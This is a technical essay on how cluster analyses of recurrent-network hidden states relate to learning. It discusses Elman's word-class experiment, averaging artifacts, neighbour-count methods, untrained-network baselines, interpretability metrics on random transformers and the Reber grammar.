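A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 18 nouns and 11 verbs. For each sentence it picked a template, such as human + "eat" + food or human + intransitive verb, and filled the slots with random words of the right class. (Elman gives the number of templates as 15, but his table lists 16.) Typical sentences were "woman smash plate", "cat move" and "man break car". Elman joined the sentences into a single stream of 27,354 words, with nothing to mark the boundaries between them. The network had 31 input units (two of them spare), 150 hidden units and 31 output units, and it went through the stream six times.

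Nobody could predict the next word in this stream with certainty. Suppose eight words are equally likely to come next. The best possible output gives each 1/8, and its squared error is $(7/8)^2+7\times(1/8)^2=0.875$. A network that turns off all its output units has an error of 1. Elman's network reached 0.88, which may be close to the best possible even though it looks poor.

Elman therefore compared the output with the true probabilities. For each point in a sentence, he collected all the sentences that were identical up to there and counted how often each word came next. He then measured the cosine of the angle between these probabilities and the network's output. The cosine is 1 when the two have the same proportions, and its mean was 0.916, with a standard deviation of 0.123. If all 16 templates are equally likely, a network that ignored the context and always predicted each word's overall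 frequency would score about 0.55.

### From nouns and verbs to breakables

The tree of the 29 mean vectors, one per word, had two main branches, one with all the verbs and one with all the nouns. The verbs formed three groups: those that always take an object, those that sometimes do, and those that never do, such as "think", "sleep" and "exist". The nouns divided into animates and inanimates. Among the animates, "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" separated from the animals, which split into small ones ("cat", "dog", "mouse") and large ones ("lion", "dragon", "monster"). The inanimates formed groups for food ("bread", "cookie", "sandwich"), breakable things ("glass", "plate") and the three remaining nouns, "book", "rock" and "car".

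Elman named the branches. The network had no information about what a dragon is, and Elman repeated Jay McClelland's comparison of its task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Even so, the tree looked like something a linguist might draw. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) describes how such analyses raised hopes of connecting networks to theories stated in symbols. Thornton quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who considered a fully interpreted cluster analysis the closest thing in neural network research to a classical theory of competence, an account of what a speaker knows.

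### How averaging can create classes

Plate's warning about averaging can be derived from the SRN equation. For small weights, $f(z)\approx\frac12+\frac14 z$. Let $W_w$ be the column of input weights that belongs to word $w$, and let $m_w$ be the average state of the context units when $w$ arrives. The mean activation vector of the word is then

$$\bar h_w \approx \tfrac12+\tfrac14\,(W_w+U m_w+b),$$

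and two words $v$ and $w$ differ by

$$\bar h_v-\bar h_w \approx \tfrac14\big[(W_v-W_w)+U(m_v-m_w)\big].$$

In an untrained network, the columns $W_v$ and $W_w$ are random, so the first term is about equally large for any two words. The second term depends on which words precede them, because $m_w$ is, to a first approximation, a constant plus $\frac14\sum_u p_w(u)\,W_u$, where $p_w(u)$ is the proportion of $w$'s occurrences that come directly after the word $u$. If two words have the same predecessors in the same proportions, the second term is close to zero. Words with different predecessors are farther apart.

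The size of the effect depends on the weights. Let $\sigma^2$ be their variance, $N$ the number of hidden units and $D^2=\sum_u (p_v(u)-p_w(u))^2$ the squared difference between the two lists of predecessors. On average, the context term then adds a fraction

$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{32}\,D^2$$

to the squared distance between the two words. With 150 hidden units and starting weights between −0.3 and 0.3, as in NETtalk, this fraction is about $0.14\,D^2$. The random columns alone make the squared distance vary by about 10% from one pair of words to another, so the effect is hard to see unless $D^2$ is near 1 or above.

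### What the templates place around each word

The templates show which branches of Elman's tree could arise in this way. Elman did not list all the words in every class, and some classes overlapped. The table below uses the simplest assignment of words to classes that fits the published examples, treats all the templates as equally likely, and leaves out four of the verbs.

| Words | What comes before | What comes after |
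|---|---|---|
| bread, cookie, sandwich | "eat" | a new sentence |
| glass, plate | "break" or "smash" | a new sentence |
| book, rock, car | a verb (3/4) or the previous sentence (1/4) | a new sentence (3/4) or "move" or "break" (1/4) |
| cat, dog, mouse | the previous sentence (2/3) or a verb (1/3) | a verb (2/3) or a new sentence (1/3) |
| man, woman, boy, girl | the previous sentence (7/9) or a verb (2/9) | any of the 11 verbs (7/9) or a new sentence (2/9) |
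| lion, dragon, monster | the previous sentence | "eat", "break" or "smash" |
| think, sleep, exist | a human | a new sentence |
| smell | a human | book, rock or car |
| chase, like | a human or a small animal | another noun of the same class |
| eat | a human or an animal | food or, after a large animal, also a human or a small animal |

Preceding words alone could produce the three groups of inanimates. "Bread" and "cookie" both come only after "eat", so their $D^2$ is zero. For "bread" and "plate", $D^2$ is 1.5, which would add about 21% to the squared distance in the untrained network described above. Preceding words also largely separate the inanimates from the animates, most of which come at the start of a sentence.

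How often each noun begins a sentence does not explain the grouping of the animates. Small animals begin a sentence in two thirds of their occurrences, humans in seven ninths and large animals in all of them. This puts humans in the middle, whereas Elman's tree groups the two kinds of animal together and sets humans apart. The verbs that follow could explain the tree. Elman mentions that large animals come before "chase", which the templates allow only if large animals also belonged to the general class of animals. In that case, small and large animals take the same verbs except for "smash", and only humans smell, think, sleep or exist. This is still not decisive, because "eat" would follow a large animal about half the time and a small one only a sixth of the time. Judged only by how often each verb follows, "cat" would be closer to "boy" than to "lion".

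The strongest evidence of learning comes from the verbs. "Smell" and "think" both follow only a human noun at the start of a sentence, so everything before them is statistically identical. They differ only in what follows, because "smell" takes an object and "think" does not. Averaging over contexts cannot separate them, and random input weights can do so only by accident. Training must therefore have produced the separate branch for "think", "sleep" and "exist", unless that branch is an accident.

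The tree's main division is between nouns and verbs, but the words that precede them do not separate the two clearly. Because nothing marks the end of a sentence, the word before a subject is the last word of the previous sentence, which is a noun in 12 of the 16 templates. "Lion" therefore follows a noun three quarters of the time, while verbs always do and "bread" never does. Measured by preceding words, "chase" is about as close to "lion" ($D^2=0.13$) as to "think" (0.15). An untrained network with small weights would probably not divide nouns from verbs reliably on this basis.

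The words that come after nouns and verbs do not separate the two classes either. Both "think" and "bread" always end a sentence, so the correct prediction after each is the same. A network whose hidden states reflected only its predictions would group "think" with "bread". The classes are defined only by the words on both sides, since every verb in the stream has a noun before and after it, and every noun has a verb on at least one side. The mean vectors of a trained network can reflect both sides, because the preceding words enter through the context units and training adds information about what follows. The first division in Elman's tree may therefore come partly from averaging and partly from learning.

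An early replication suggests that this division is fragile. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network with 150 hidden units on the same small grammar and averaged its states by word, as Elman had done. Nouns and verbs separated poorly, and the classes within each were partly mixed. The network's error relative to the true probabilities was also higher, at 0.2 compared with Elman's 0.05. Chater and Conkey thought their local input code might be responsible, but Elman's published experiment also used a local code. The worse tree could reflect the network's poorer training, or the noun–verb division may not be very robust in this stream, for the reasons above.

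### Clustering every token

Elman answered Plate by clustering all the activation vectors without averaging them. The full tree was too large to print, but Elman reported that its upper part would be identical to the tree of averages. Each word's branch continued into its tokens, and no token appeared under another word's branch.

An untrained network should also produce this result. The states for two tokens of the same word share the term $W_w$ and differ only by $\frac14 U(h-h')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are the preceding states. With the weights assumed earlier, each step reduces the squared difference between two states to about 28% of its size. If the squared distance between two different words with the same history is set to 1, the squared distance between two tokens of one word with unrelated histories is only about 0.39, so the current input is enough to make the tokens of each word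 cluster.

Later theory supports this. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that small weights make the state update a contraction, which shrinks the differences between states at every step. The latest inputs therefore dominate the state. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková report that clusters in untrained networks correspond to recent inputs.

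Elman's other finding, that the upper part of the tree stayed the same, seems more relevant because Plate's objection concerns the classes of words. But the linkage rule can bring the averages back in. Suppose that the tokens of two words have already formed groups $A$ and $B$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The average squared distance over all pairs with one token in each group is

$$\|\bar a-\bar b\|^2+V_A+V_B,$$

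where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the mean squared distances of the tokens from their own group's mean. Average linkage on squared distances would therefore compare the same mean vectors as before, with an adjustment for how spread out each word's tokens are. Elman did not name the linkage rule, and single or complete linkage would behave differently. But clustering the tokens does not by itself remove the effect that Plate described.

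### The tokens of "boy" and "girl"

Elman printed part of the token tree, showing some occurrences of "boy" and "girl". With a few exceptions, tokens at the start of a sentence formed one group and tokens at the end formed another. The tokens at the end grouped further by the words before them. The subtrees for "boy" and "girl" looked alike, and Elman concluded that two occurrences of "John" would differ in the same way as the corresponding occurrences of "Mary". He saw this as a way for a network to represent both a word in general and its particular uses, without the explicit labels that a symbolic program would need.

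The similarity of the subtrees is not evidence of learning. In the approximation for small weights, the difference between two tokens of "boy" is $\frac14 U(h-h')$, which does not depend on the word, so the same two contexts produce the same difference for "girl". In a trained network with larger weights, the curvature of the S-shaped function could disturb this parallel, so it is somewhat interesting that it survived.

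The grouping of the sentence-initial tokens is more informative. These tokens can follow "bread", "plate", "think" or any other word that can end a sentence. In an untrained network, these words leave different traces in the context units, and there is no reason to expect "boy" after "bread" to be closer to "boy" after "think" than to "boy" after "chase". But after both "bread" and "think", the network should predict the start of a new sentence. Training can therefore bring the states after these two words closer together or reduce the effect of their differences on the next state. The input did not mark sentence boundaries, so a single group of sentence-initial tokens suggests that the network had learned something about where sentences end. Elman showed this for only two words and did not measure how clear the grouping was.

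### A word the network had never seen

In another test, Elman gave the trained network a new word, "zog". He kept the weights fixed, generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" in place of "man", and repeated the averaging and clustering. "Zog" took the place "man" had held in the original tree, among the nouns for humans. Elman compared this to how a person uses word order to guess an unfamiliar word's meaning.

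If "zog" used one of the two spare input units, that unit had always been off during training, so its weights were still at their random starting values and could not have produced this result. The verbs after "zog" could not have produced it either, because a hidden state depends only on the current word and the words before it. The remaining source is the context term $U m_w$, which is the same for "zog" as for "man". The weights in $U$ are learned, so the result is more than Plate's effect in an untrained network. But it comes from the same averaging over preceding words, and it indicates that this averaging considerably influenced the trained network's tree.

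Surprisingly, "zog" was grouped with the humans in particular, although the contexts that precede humans and small animals are very similar. Perhaps the hidden states for humans, the most common subjects, are close to the network's default state at the start of a sentence, and an input with small random weights changes that state very little. If so, "zog" might have been grouped with the humans even if it had replaced "cat". Elman reported only one substitution, so there is no way to tell.

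The test could not work for some words. "Think" and "smell" follow the same words, so "zog" would have practically the same mean vector in place of either. It could not cluster with the intransitive verbs when it replaced "think" and with the verbs that take objects when it replaced "smell". Context can place a new word only as precisely as the preceding words allow, and the rest of the tree requires input weights that the network has learned for each word.

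### Word trees from speech to one child

The simplest way to avoid Plate's objection is to cluster those input weights directly. With a local code, the column $W_w$ is the same in every context, so there is nothing to average. Before training, the columns are random and contain no classes. The equivalent in modern language models is the word embedding, a list of learned weights for each word in the vocabulary. In *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala cite work from 2013 in which the input weights of networks trained on very large collections of text formed clusters much like Elman's.

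Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, applied Elman's approach to speech heard by a single child. The child wore a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week, and the transcripts covered ages 6 to 25 months. After removing the child's own speech, they had 37,486 utterances with about 250,000 words and punctuation marks, and a vocabulary of 2,350. They estimated that the training data was at most 4% of what a child hears in the first two years.

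They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra units that control what it remembers, to predict the next word. They then clustered the embeddings of 24 common nouns, 12 transitive verbs and 12 intransitive verbs by cosine similarity. Nouns and verbs formed two large clusters, and transitive and intransitive verbs formed smaller clusters within the verb cluster. In a second tree, with six nouns from each of eight categories, most of the distinct clusters matched a category such as animals, clothing or body parts. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" were close together because the parent had read the child a picture book about a farm.

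Because the embeddings started out random, this structure is good evidence of learning. According to the appendix by Wang and colleagues, the LSTM used the same weights for a word at the input and at the output. Training adjusts a word's input weights according to what follows it, and its output weights according to the contexts in which it should be predicted. The shared embedding therefore combines the two kinds of information needed to separate nouns from verbs in Elman's templates. Wang and colleagues report in a note that averaging hidden states, as Elman did, gave similar results.

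The choice of words made these trees tidier than a tree of the whole vocabulary would be. Wang and colleagues left out words with more than one category and verbs that can be either transitive or intransitive, including "see", "like" and "think", which were all in Elman's experiment. They also dropped five categories of noun, including people and furniture, because the words did not form coherent groups or were too few. Excluding ambiguous words is reasonable, since they have no single correct place in a tree. But leaving out categories because they do not cluster makes it less impressive that the remaining ones do. A fixed list of words would avoid this problem. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), for example, uses 68 words in six categories from an established inventory of children's early vocabulary.

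Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network distinguished nouns from verbs in its predictions. They removed a noun or verb from each of 2,412 contexts, such as "we are going to ___ here", and filled the gap with every noun and verb in the vocabulary. They then added up the probabilities the network gave the resulting sentences for each class. The correct class had the higher total in 98.0% of cases. Always choosing "verb" would have been right in 65%. This is stronger evidence than a tree judged by eye, but it does not show that the network used the clusters in its embeddings to make the distinction.

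In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) examined how much these results depended on the particular child and network. They trained six networks, including small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Their data came from three children, a sample of Wikipedia of similar size, and a collection of speech to many children that was more than 30 times larger. Nouns and verbs separated in every case, with some overlap. On the fill-in test, the networks trained on a single child's data chose the correct class in 94% to 98% of cases, but they were close to chance at matching a verb to a subject across a relative clause.

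A simpler network in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests why. It had no recurrent connections and predicted a missing word from its neighbours, ignoring their order. It worked best with just one word on each side, and its clusters of nouns and verbs were as clear as the LSTM's. Even in natural speech, then, a word's immediate neighbours contain enough information to separate common nouns from common verbs. The network's categories of noun were less clear. "Cars" and "trucks" were close to other plurals and to words like "milk" and "bread", but far from "car" and "truck". This makes sense for a network that uses only the adjacent words, since "a" can come before "car" but not before "cars" or "milk".

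## Word classes without a trained network

The simplest network in the study by Wang and colleagues separated nouns from verbs with only one word of context on each side. If so little context is enough, one could count each word's neighbours instead of using a network. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh did this in two 1992 papers and compared their results with Elman's. Other researchers used a network with random weights.

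### Three averages from one network

Chater and Conkey repeated Elman's experiment, got a poor tree, and suspected that the averaging was the cause. Elman had averaged hidden states by the word the network had just read. But a hidden state also has to retain any earlier input that helps the prediction, so the current word may not be the best basis for sorting the states. For each word, Chater and Conkey instead averaged the states just before the word arrived, from which the network should have predicted it. They also tried averaging the change in state that each word caused.

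Let $\bar h_w$ again be the mean state after word $w$, and $m_w$ the mean state just before it. The three measures compare as follows.

| Average for each word | Symbol | Nouns and verbs | Matching statistic of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the word | $\bar h_w$ | poorly separated | which words follow |
| State before the word | $m_w$ | well separated | which words precede |
| Change in state | $\bar h_w - m_w$ | well separated | how the word changes the probabilities of what comes next |

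Chater and Conkey calculated how often each word followed each other word and clustered these lists of probabilities directly. The resulting tree was very similar to the network's first one, including its poor separation. They reported similar agreement for the other two measures but printed only the first comparison. They thought the trees looked as they did because the network was sampling statistics of the text, which limited how good the clusters could be. They predicted that a more thorough training method would produce much the same clusters.

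In Elman's templates, the following words do not separate nouns from verbs, so a tree based on them has to be poor. This explains Chater and Conkey's result better than Elman's. Elman also used the first measure, but his network had a quarter of the error and its tree separated nouns from verbs cleanly. If hidden states reflected only the probabilities of the next word, better training should have brought "think" and "bread" closer together, since both end a sentence, but they ended up on opposite sides of the tree. Elman's states must therefore have also kept something about the preceding words, so the match with next-word counts does not extend to his network, which made the method famous.

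The second measure produced better clusters, but it is also the one most exposed to Plate's warning about averaging. The network has not yet read the word $w$ when it is in the states that make up $m_w$, so this average depends only on what came before. In an untrained network with small weights, the squared distance between two such averages is about

$$\|m_v-m_w\|^2 \approx \frac{N\sigma^2}{16}\,D^2 ,$$

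where $D^2$ is, as before, the squared difference between the two words' lists of predecessors. Apart from random variation, that is just the distance between the raw counts on another scale. A network that had learned nothing would therefore give roughly the tree of the preceding words.

Training may still have contributed to the division between nouns and verbs. Judged only by the words that precede them, "chase" is about as close to "lion" as to "think". To separate "chase" from "lion", the network has to be in a different state after a "boy" that begins a sentence, with a verb still to come, than after a "boy" that ends one. Chater and Conkey did not report a corresponding tree for an untrained network, which would have shown whether training contributed.

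### Counting neighbours

Linguists often classify words by replacement. If one word can take another's place in a sentence, the two probably belong to the same class. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, made this test statistical. Under their version, two words should go in the same class if they have similar neighbours in a large body of text.

Finch and Chater require that the comparison not depend on how common the words are. Suppose someone replaces every occurrence of a word with one of two invented words, choosing the first with probability $p$. The measure should rate the two new words as similar even if one is much rarer than the other. Raw counts fail this test, as the invented example in the table shows. The table gives the number of times a common noun, a rare noun, a common verb and a rare verb each occur next to certain words. The figures in brackets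 rank the five counts in each row from lowest to highest.

| Word | "the" before | "to" before | "the" after | "is" after | "and" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 80 (5) | 10 (2) | 4 (1) | 20 (3) | 30 (4) |
| lamp | 9 (5) | 1 (2) | 0 (1) | 4 (4) | 3 (3) |
| take | 2 (2) | 60 (5) | 50 (4) | 1 (1) | 5 (3) |
| fetch | 0 (1) | 7 (4) | 8 (5) | 1 (2) | 2 (3) |

By Euclidean distance between the counts, the closest pair is "lamp" and "fetch", at 13.8, simply because both are rare. "House" and "lamp" are 78 apart. Finch and Chater used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranks and ignores the size of the counts:

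$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between two words' ranks in a column and $n$ is the number of columns. "House" and "lamp" differ by one rank in two columns, so $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. For "take" and "fetch" it is 0.8, and for a noun and a verb it lies between −0.6 and −1. With $(1-\rho)/2$ as the distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the nouns merge at 0.05 and the verbs at 0.10. Under average linkage the two pairs join at 0.91.

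Finch and Chater did this with 40 million words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. They clustered the 1,000 most common words. For each one, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in each of four positions, the two before it and the two after, which gave 600 counts per word.

Even before clustering, the nearest neighbours of words made partial sense. The closest words to "south" were "east", "west" and "north", followed by "war", "public" and "government". The cluster tree had branches for many categories, including determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, numbers, auxiliaries, countries, and subject and object pronouns. Lower in the tree, some words were grouped by meaning. "Finally" was next to "eventually", "thus" was next to "therefore", and words like "software", "database" and "keyboard" formed a separate branch.

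Finch and Chater set aside a few items with no clear class, such as single letters and "edu". Of the rest, fewer than 5% were in a branch whose label did not fit them. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they labelled each branch after seeing which class was most common in it, and they used more than 20 branches, some with the same label. More branches make a low error rate easier to achieve, and with one branch per word the rate would be zero. Still, random branches of about 50 words each would misplace far more than 5%, so most of the agreement with grammar must come from the counts.

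One limitation is that every word gets a single place in the tree. Words such as "fire", which can be a noun or a verb, formed a branch of their own. Finch and Chater partly solved this by clustering short sequences. They cut the tree into classes, replaced each word in the text with its class, and compared the contexts in which sequences of classes appeared. This also pools data from many word sequences. If one class has 20 words and another 600, a single pair of classes stands for up to 12,000 pairs of words. The tightest groups resembled noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases. The ambiguous class behaved like the nouns after a determiner such as "the", and like the verbs before an object pronoun.

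Finch and Chater applied the same method to letters. They described each letter by the letters around it, asked for two groups, and got an exact division into vowels and consonants. This bears directly on NETtalk, because the division came from neighbouring letters alone, without phonetic targets or training on pronunciation. Rosenberg's spelling table had already shown something similar for the arrangement within the vowels. The comparison with NETtalk is inexact, since its trees contained sounds or letter-sound pairs rather than plain letters. When Finch and Chater used sounds, from a small sample of 12,000 phonemes of transcribed speech, the division was only approximate, and the "ng" sound was grouped with the vowels.

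They grouped the letters and sounds with a small neural network and built a larger one for words. The larger network's first layer used Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection whenever the units it joins are active together, so the layer's weights became a table of neighbour counts. A second layer sorted 2,000 words into 100 groups. Most of the groups were recognisable, although one contained "jesus", "japan", "george" and "engineering".

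Finch and Chater had two objections to Elman's approach. First, they thought next-word prediction would become too difficult with a realistic grammar and vocabulary. Later networks have managed it, including those that Wang and colleagues trained on the speech one child heard. The second objection has held up better. They argued that because a cluster analysis of simple counts gives equally good classes, it is unclear how much of the statistical work the network is doing.

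### Clusters before training

A recurrent network with random weights also sorts its inputs, according to what it has read most recently. The simplest illustration has one hidden unit, whose state $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, and two input letters. Reading "a" changes the state to $x/3$, and reading "b" changes it to $x/3+2/3$. Whatever the state was before, it lies between 0 and 1/3 after an "a" and between 2/3 and 1 after a "b". The letter before the last one decides the position within that third:

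| Last two letters | Range of states |
|---|---|
| a, a | 0 to 0.11 |
| b, a | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| a, b | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| b, b | 0.89 to 1 |

Each earlier letter divides the ranges again. A dendrogram of these states would split first by the last letter and then by the one before it. The apparent hierarchy of categories would come entirely from two fixed rules, each of which shrinks the space and moves it to a different place.

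In an SRN, each possible input likewise defines a map from the old hidden state to the new one. When two copies of the network in states $x$ and $y$ read the same word, the word's own contribution to the units' inputs is the same in both. The S-shaped function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the new states $f_s(x)$ and $f_s(y)$ satisfy

$$\|f_s(x)-f_s(y)\| \le C\,\|x-y\|, \qquad C=\tfrac14\|U\| ,$$

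where $\|U\|$ is the largest factor by which the context weights can stretch a vector. Tiňo and colleagues apply this step repeatedly. No two states of $N$ units can be more than $\sqrt N$ apart, so two sequences that end in the same $k$ symbols lead to states at most $C^k\sqrt N$ apart. If $C$ is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero as the shared ending gets longer.

Tiňo and colleagues used 16 hidden units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. For random weights of this size, $C$ is about 0.6, so after five shared symbols the states are at most about 0.3 apart in a space 4 units across. With the weights assumed earlier for Elman's larger network, $C$ is slightly above 1, so the bound does not show that the states get closer. But the bound is for the worst case, and a typical difference between states would still shrink at each step.

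In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) demonstrated the effect on a well-known example. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had trained SRNs on strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar used in psychology experiments. Each string in the grammar is a path through a diagram with numbered states. They attributed the trained network's clusters to the prediction task, although their own cluster tree from before training already grouped the hidden states by the latest symbol.

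Kolen drew the weights of a network with only two hidden units from a normal distribution and did not train it. The hidden states after all Reber strings of up to eight letters formed clear clumps according to the last two letters. In this grammar the last two letters almost always determine the state (the pair "pv" appears in Kolen's tree under two different states), so the clumps corresponded to states of the grammar. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery of recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training". On this view, training mainly adjusts how the output layer uses the clusters.

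The tree does not fully support the conclusion. Strings that end in different letters can lead to the same state of the grammar, but the random network leaves them in separate branches. State 2, for instance, can follow "t", "p" or "x". The network sorted strings by their recent letters without training, but it would need training to bring these branches together. Kolen pointed out that an output layer could give several separate clusters the same label. This is true of an output layer of unlimited power, but an SRN has only one layer of output weights, and Kolen accepted that training must arrange the clusters so that this layer can use them.

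Chater and Conkey designed a task that also shows how much an SRN depends on the trace left by its random weights. The network read random bits and had to output the bit from one or two steps earlier. With a delay of two, SRNs trained in Elman's way mostly had a squared error near 0.25, the same as always answering 0.5. A network trained by tracing errors back through several time steps reached 0.03. Elman's procedure does not trace errors back this way, so it can improve the use of old information only if some of that information reaches the context units anyway. Chater and Conkey noted that having more hidden units makes this more likely to happen by chance.

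### Predicting from random states

If clusters exist before training, one can measure how useful they are. Tiňo and colleagues ran a training sequence through a network with fixed weights, divided the hidden states into up to 300 regions, and counted which symbols followed each region. They then used these counts, instead of the network's own output, to predict new data. The same procedure can be applied before and after training, so any difference in the predictions comes from how the hidden states are arranged.

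They compared two sequences, each written in four symbols. One recorded changes in the activity of a laser, whose behaviour depends mainly on its recent past. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order. To predict the second half of a long string, a network has to remember all of the first half. They also tested Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols and, in the version shown here, use earlier ones only where that improves the prediction. A lower score in the table means that the model gave the test sequence a higher probability. Guessing equally among the four symbols would score 1.

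| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Regions of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Regions of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| The trained network's own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the untrained states provided about 97% of the improvement over guessing. Tiňo and colleagues calculated that no predictor could do better than about 0.48 on the nested strings, because the beginning of each string is random. The untrained regions scored 0.20 above that limit, and training removed more than four fifths of the gap.

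Tiňo and colleagues therefore disagreed with Kolen about whether clusters in an untrained network mean anything. They regarded the clusters as useful contexts for prediction, since sequences with the same recent symbols often continue in the same way. They agreed that such clusters are no evidence of learning, and recommended the untrained network and the variable-memory Markov model as the standard baselines. Their untrained predictor had still learned something, however, because the random weights only grouped the histories, and the probabilities came from counting what followed in the training sequence.

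The term for this effect, architectural bias, came from Christiansen and Chater's *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999). That study trained SRNs on increasingly complex recursive sequences and applied discriminant analysis to the hidden states before and after training. According to Tiňo and colleagues, it found some useful organisation before training. The comparison was a sensible precaution, because Bullinaria had found that discriminant analysis could separate even randomly assigned groups.

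### Random transformers

The same problem now arises with much larger networks. One way researchers look for structure in a language model today is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activation vectors. Its hidden layer has many more units than the vectors have dimensions, but only a few can be active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these units, or latents, will stand for one recognisable feature of the text. There can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often have another language model write an explanation of each one, and then test how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

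Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this procedure would give different results for a model that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model, on the model before training, and on two versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, one of which kept the trained input word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector every time a word or word fragment occurred, so that no word or fragment had a consistent input code.

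The scores differed least between trained and random weights in the largest model tested, where the explanations scored about as well for both and the control stayed near chance. The smallest model showed a clearer advantage for training. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers in which such scores did distinguish trained models from random ones.

A simple additional measure found a difference. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activity was spread over different words or word fragments, as the entropy

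$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activity that falls on item $i$. A latent that responds to only one item has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, the entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

Many latents of a random model therefore respond to one word or a handful of words. Such responses are easy to explain in a sentence, so the explanations score well. Similarly, the states of an untrained SRN group by the latest word. The control confirms that the structure enters with the input, because nothing is left to explain when the same word no longer has the same code each time. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find only such features in trained models. They recommend routinely including a random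 baseline, together with measures of how abstract a feature is.

### A theory of competence or a description of the text

What a cluster analysis explains depends on how one interprets these baselines. Andy Clark's high opinion of the method rested on a particular idea of explanation. *Connectionism, Competence, and Explanation* (Clark, 1990) describes a competence model as the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. Such a model is more detailed than a statement of which outputs belong to which inputs, but it leaves the exact algorithm open. According to Clark, its purpose is to pick out a class of algorithms by what they have in common.

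NETtalk seems to fit the idea that a cluster tree shows the structure of one kind of solution. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks had different weights but nearly the same tree, so the tree describes something that all three solutions share. But counts of neighbouring letters and words also separate vowels from consonants and nouns from verbs, without a network or a pronunciation task. If a description fits every method that is sensitive to the text, it is hard to regard it as the structure of one kind of solution.

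Thornton concluded from the Edinburgh work that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly reveal statistical properties of the environment in which the network learned, and little about the network itself. He reasoned that if an SRN only samples a certain statistic, nothing important can come from its being a network. He did not think this made the classes uninteresting, since real categories may well be based on statistical regularities. He also noted that the evidence covered only one domain, language, and one type of network.

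Thornton's disagreement with Clark is fairly narrow. He accepted that the statistical account is a theory of what these networks compute, independent of how they compute it, which is close to a competence model. But he denied that one needs the hidden layer to find that theory.

A good defence of the networks is that a learner will not necessarily find a statistic just because it is available in the text, and finding it is a large part of learning from text. Finch and Chater decided in advance which positions to count and which 150 neighbours to include. They chose rank correlation from several candidates because it gave a tree that agreed with orthodox linguistics. An SRN has no such help and must learn which features of the past are worth keeping from its prediction errors alone.

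In an experiment run for another purpose, Chater and Conkey trained SRNs on a stream of bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they were the same. Any two bits within two places of each other are statistically independent, so the neighbours of 0 have the same distribution as those of 1, and the counting method cannot tell 0 and 1 apart. An SRN with ten hidden units nevertheless reduced its squared error on the predictable bits from 0.25, the level of guessing, to about 0.10. Small random weights are of little help here either, because they keep the units in the nearly linear range, where they cannot compute this rule.

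One could still call the rule a statistic of the stream in the broad sense that counts of three successive bits would reveal it. In that sense, everything a network can learn from a text is a statistic of the text, and Thornton's claim is true of all learning. The claim is specific to cluster analysis only if the statistic is specified beforehand. It then implies that the network's tree will match the tree built from that statistic, even where the task would favour a different grouping.

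Changing the task but not the text would test this. Two SRNs with the same initial weights could be trained on Elman's stream of sentences, one to predict the next word and the other to reproduce the previous one. Only the first would benefit from separating "smell" from "think", which differ only in what follows them, and so from giving "think", "sleep" and "exist" their own branch. If both networks produced the same tree, it would have to come from the input statistics or the architecture. If only the first network's tree had that branch, the branch would have to come from the prediction task. A third network with its weights left random would show how much of the remaining structure needed no training.

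## Clusters compared with the states of a known grammar

Nobody can list the hidden states that a network needs for English, so researchers judge a tree of words partly by how sensible it looks. David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland avoided this problem by training SRNs on the Reber grammar, whose states they knew in advance. Kolen's untrained network sorted strings from this grammar by their last letters, but left strings that lead to the same state in separate branches. Because the grammar's states are known, researchers can check whether training brings these strings together.

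### A grammar with six states

A finite-state grammar produces a string by moving between a fixed set of states and writing a letter at each move. The Reber grammar starts in state 0.

| State | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | t to state 1, p to state 2 |
| 1 | s back to state 1, x to state 3 |
| 2 | t back to state 2, v to state 4 |
| 3 | x to state 2, s to state 5 |
| 4 | p to state 3, v to state 5 |
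| 5 | end of string |

The string "txxvv" passes through states 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Every letter appears on two different moves, so the latest letter alone does not determine what can follow. After the first x in this string, the next letter must be x or s, and after the second it must be t or v.

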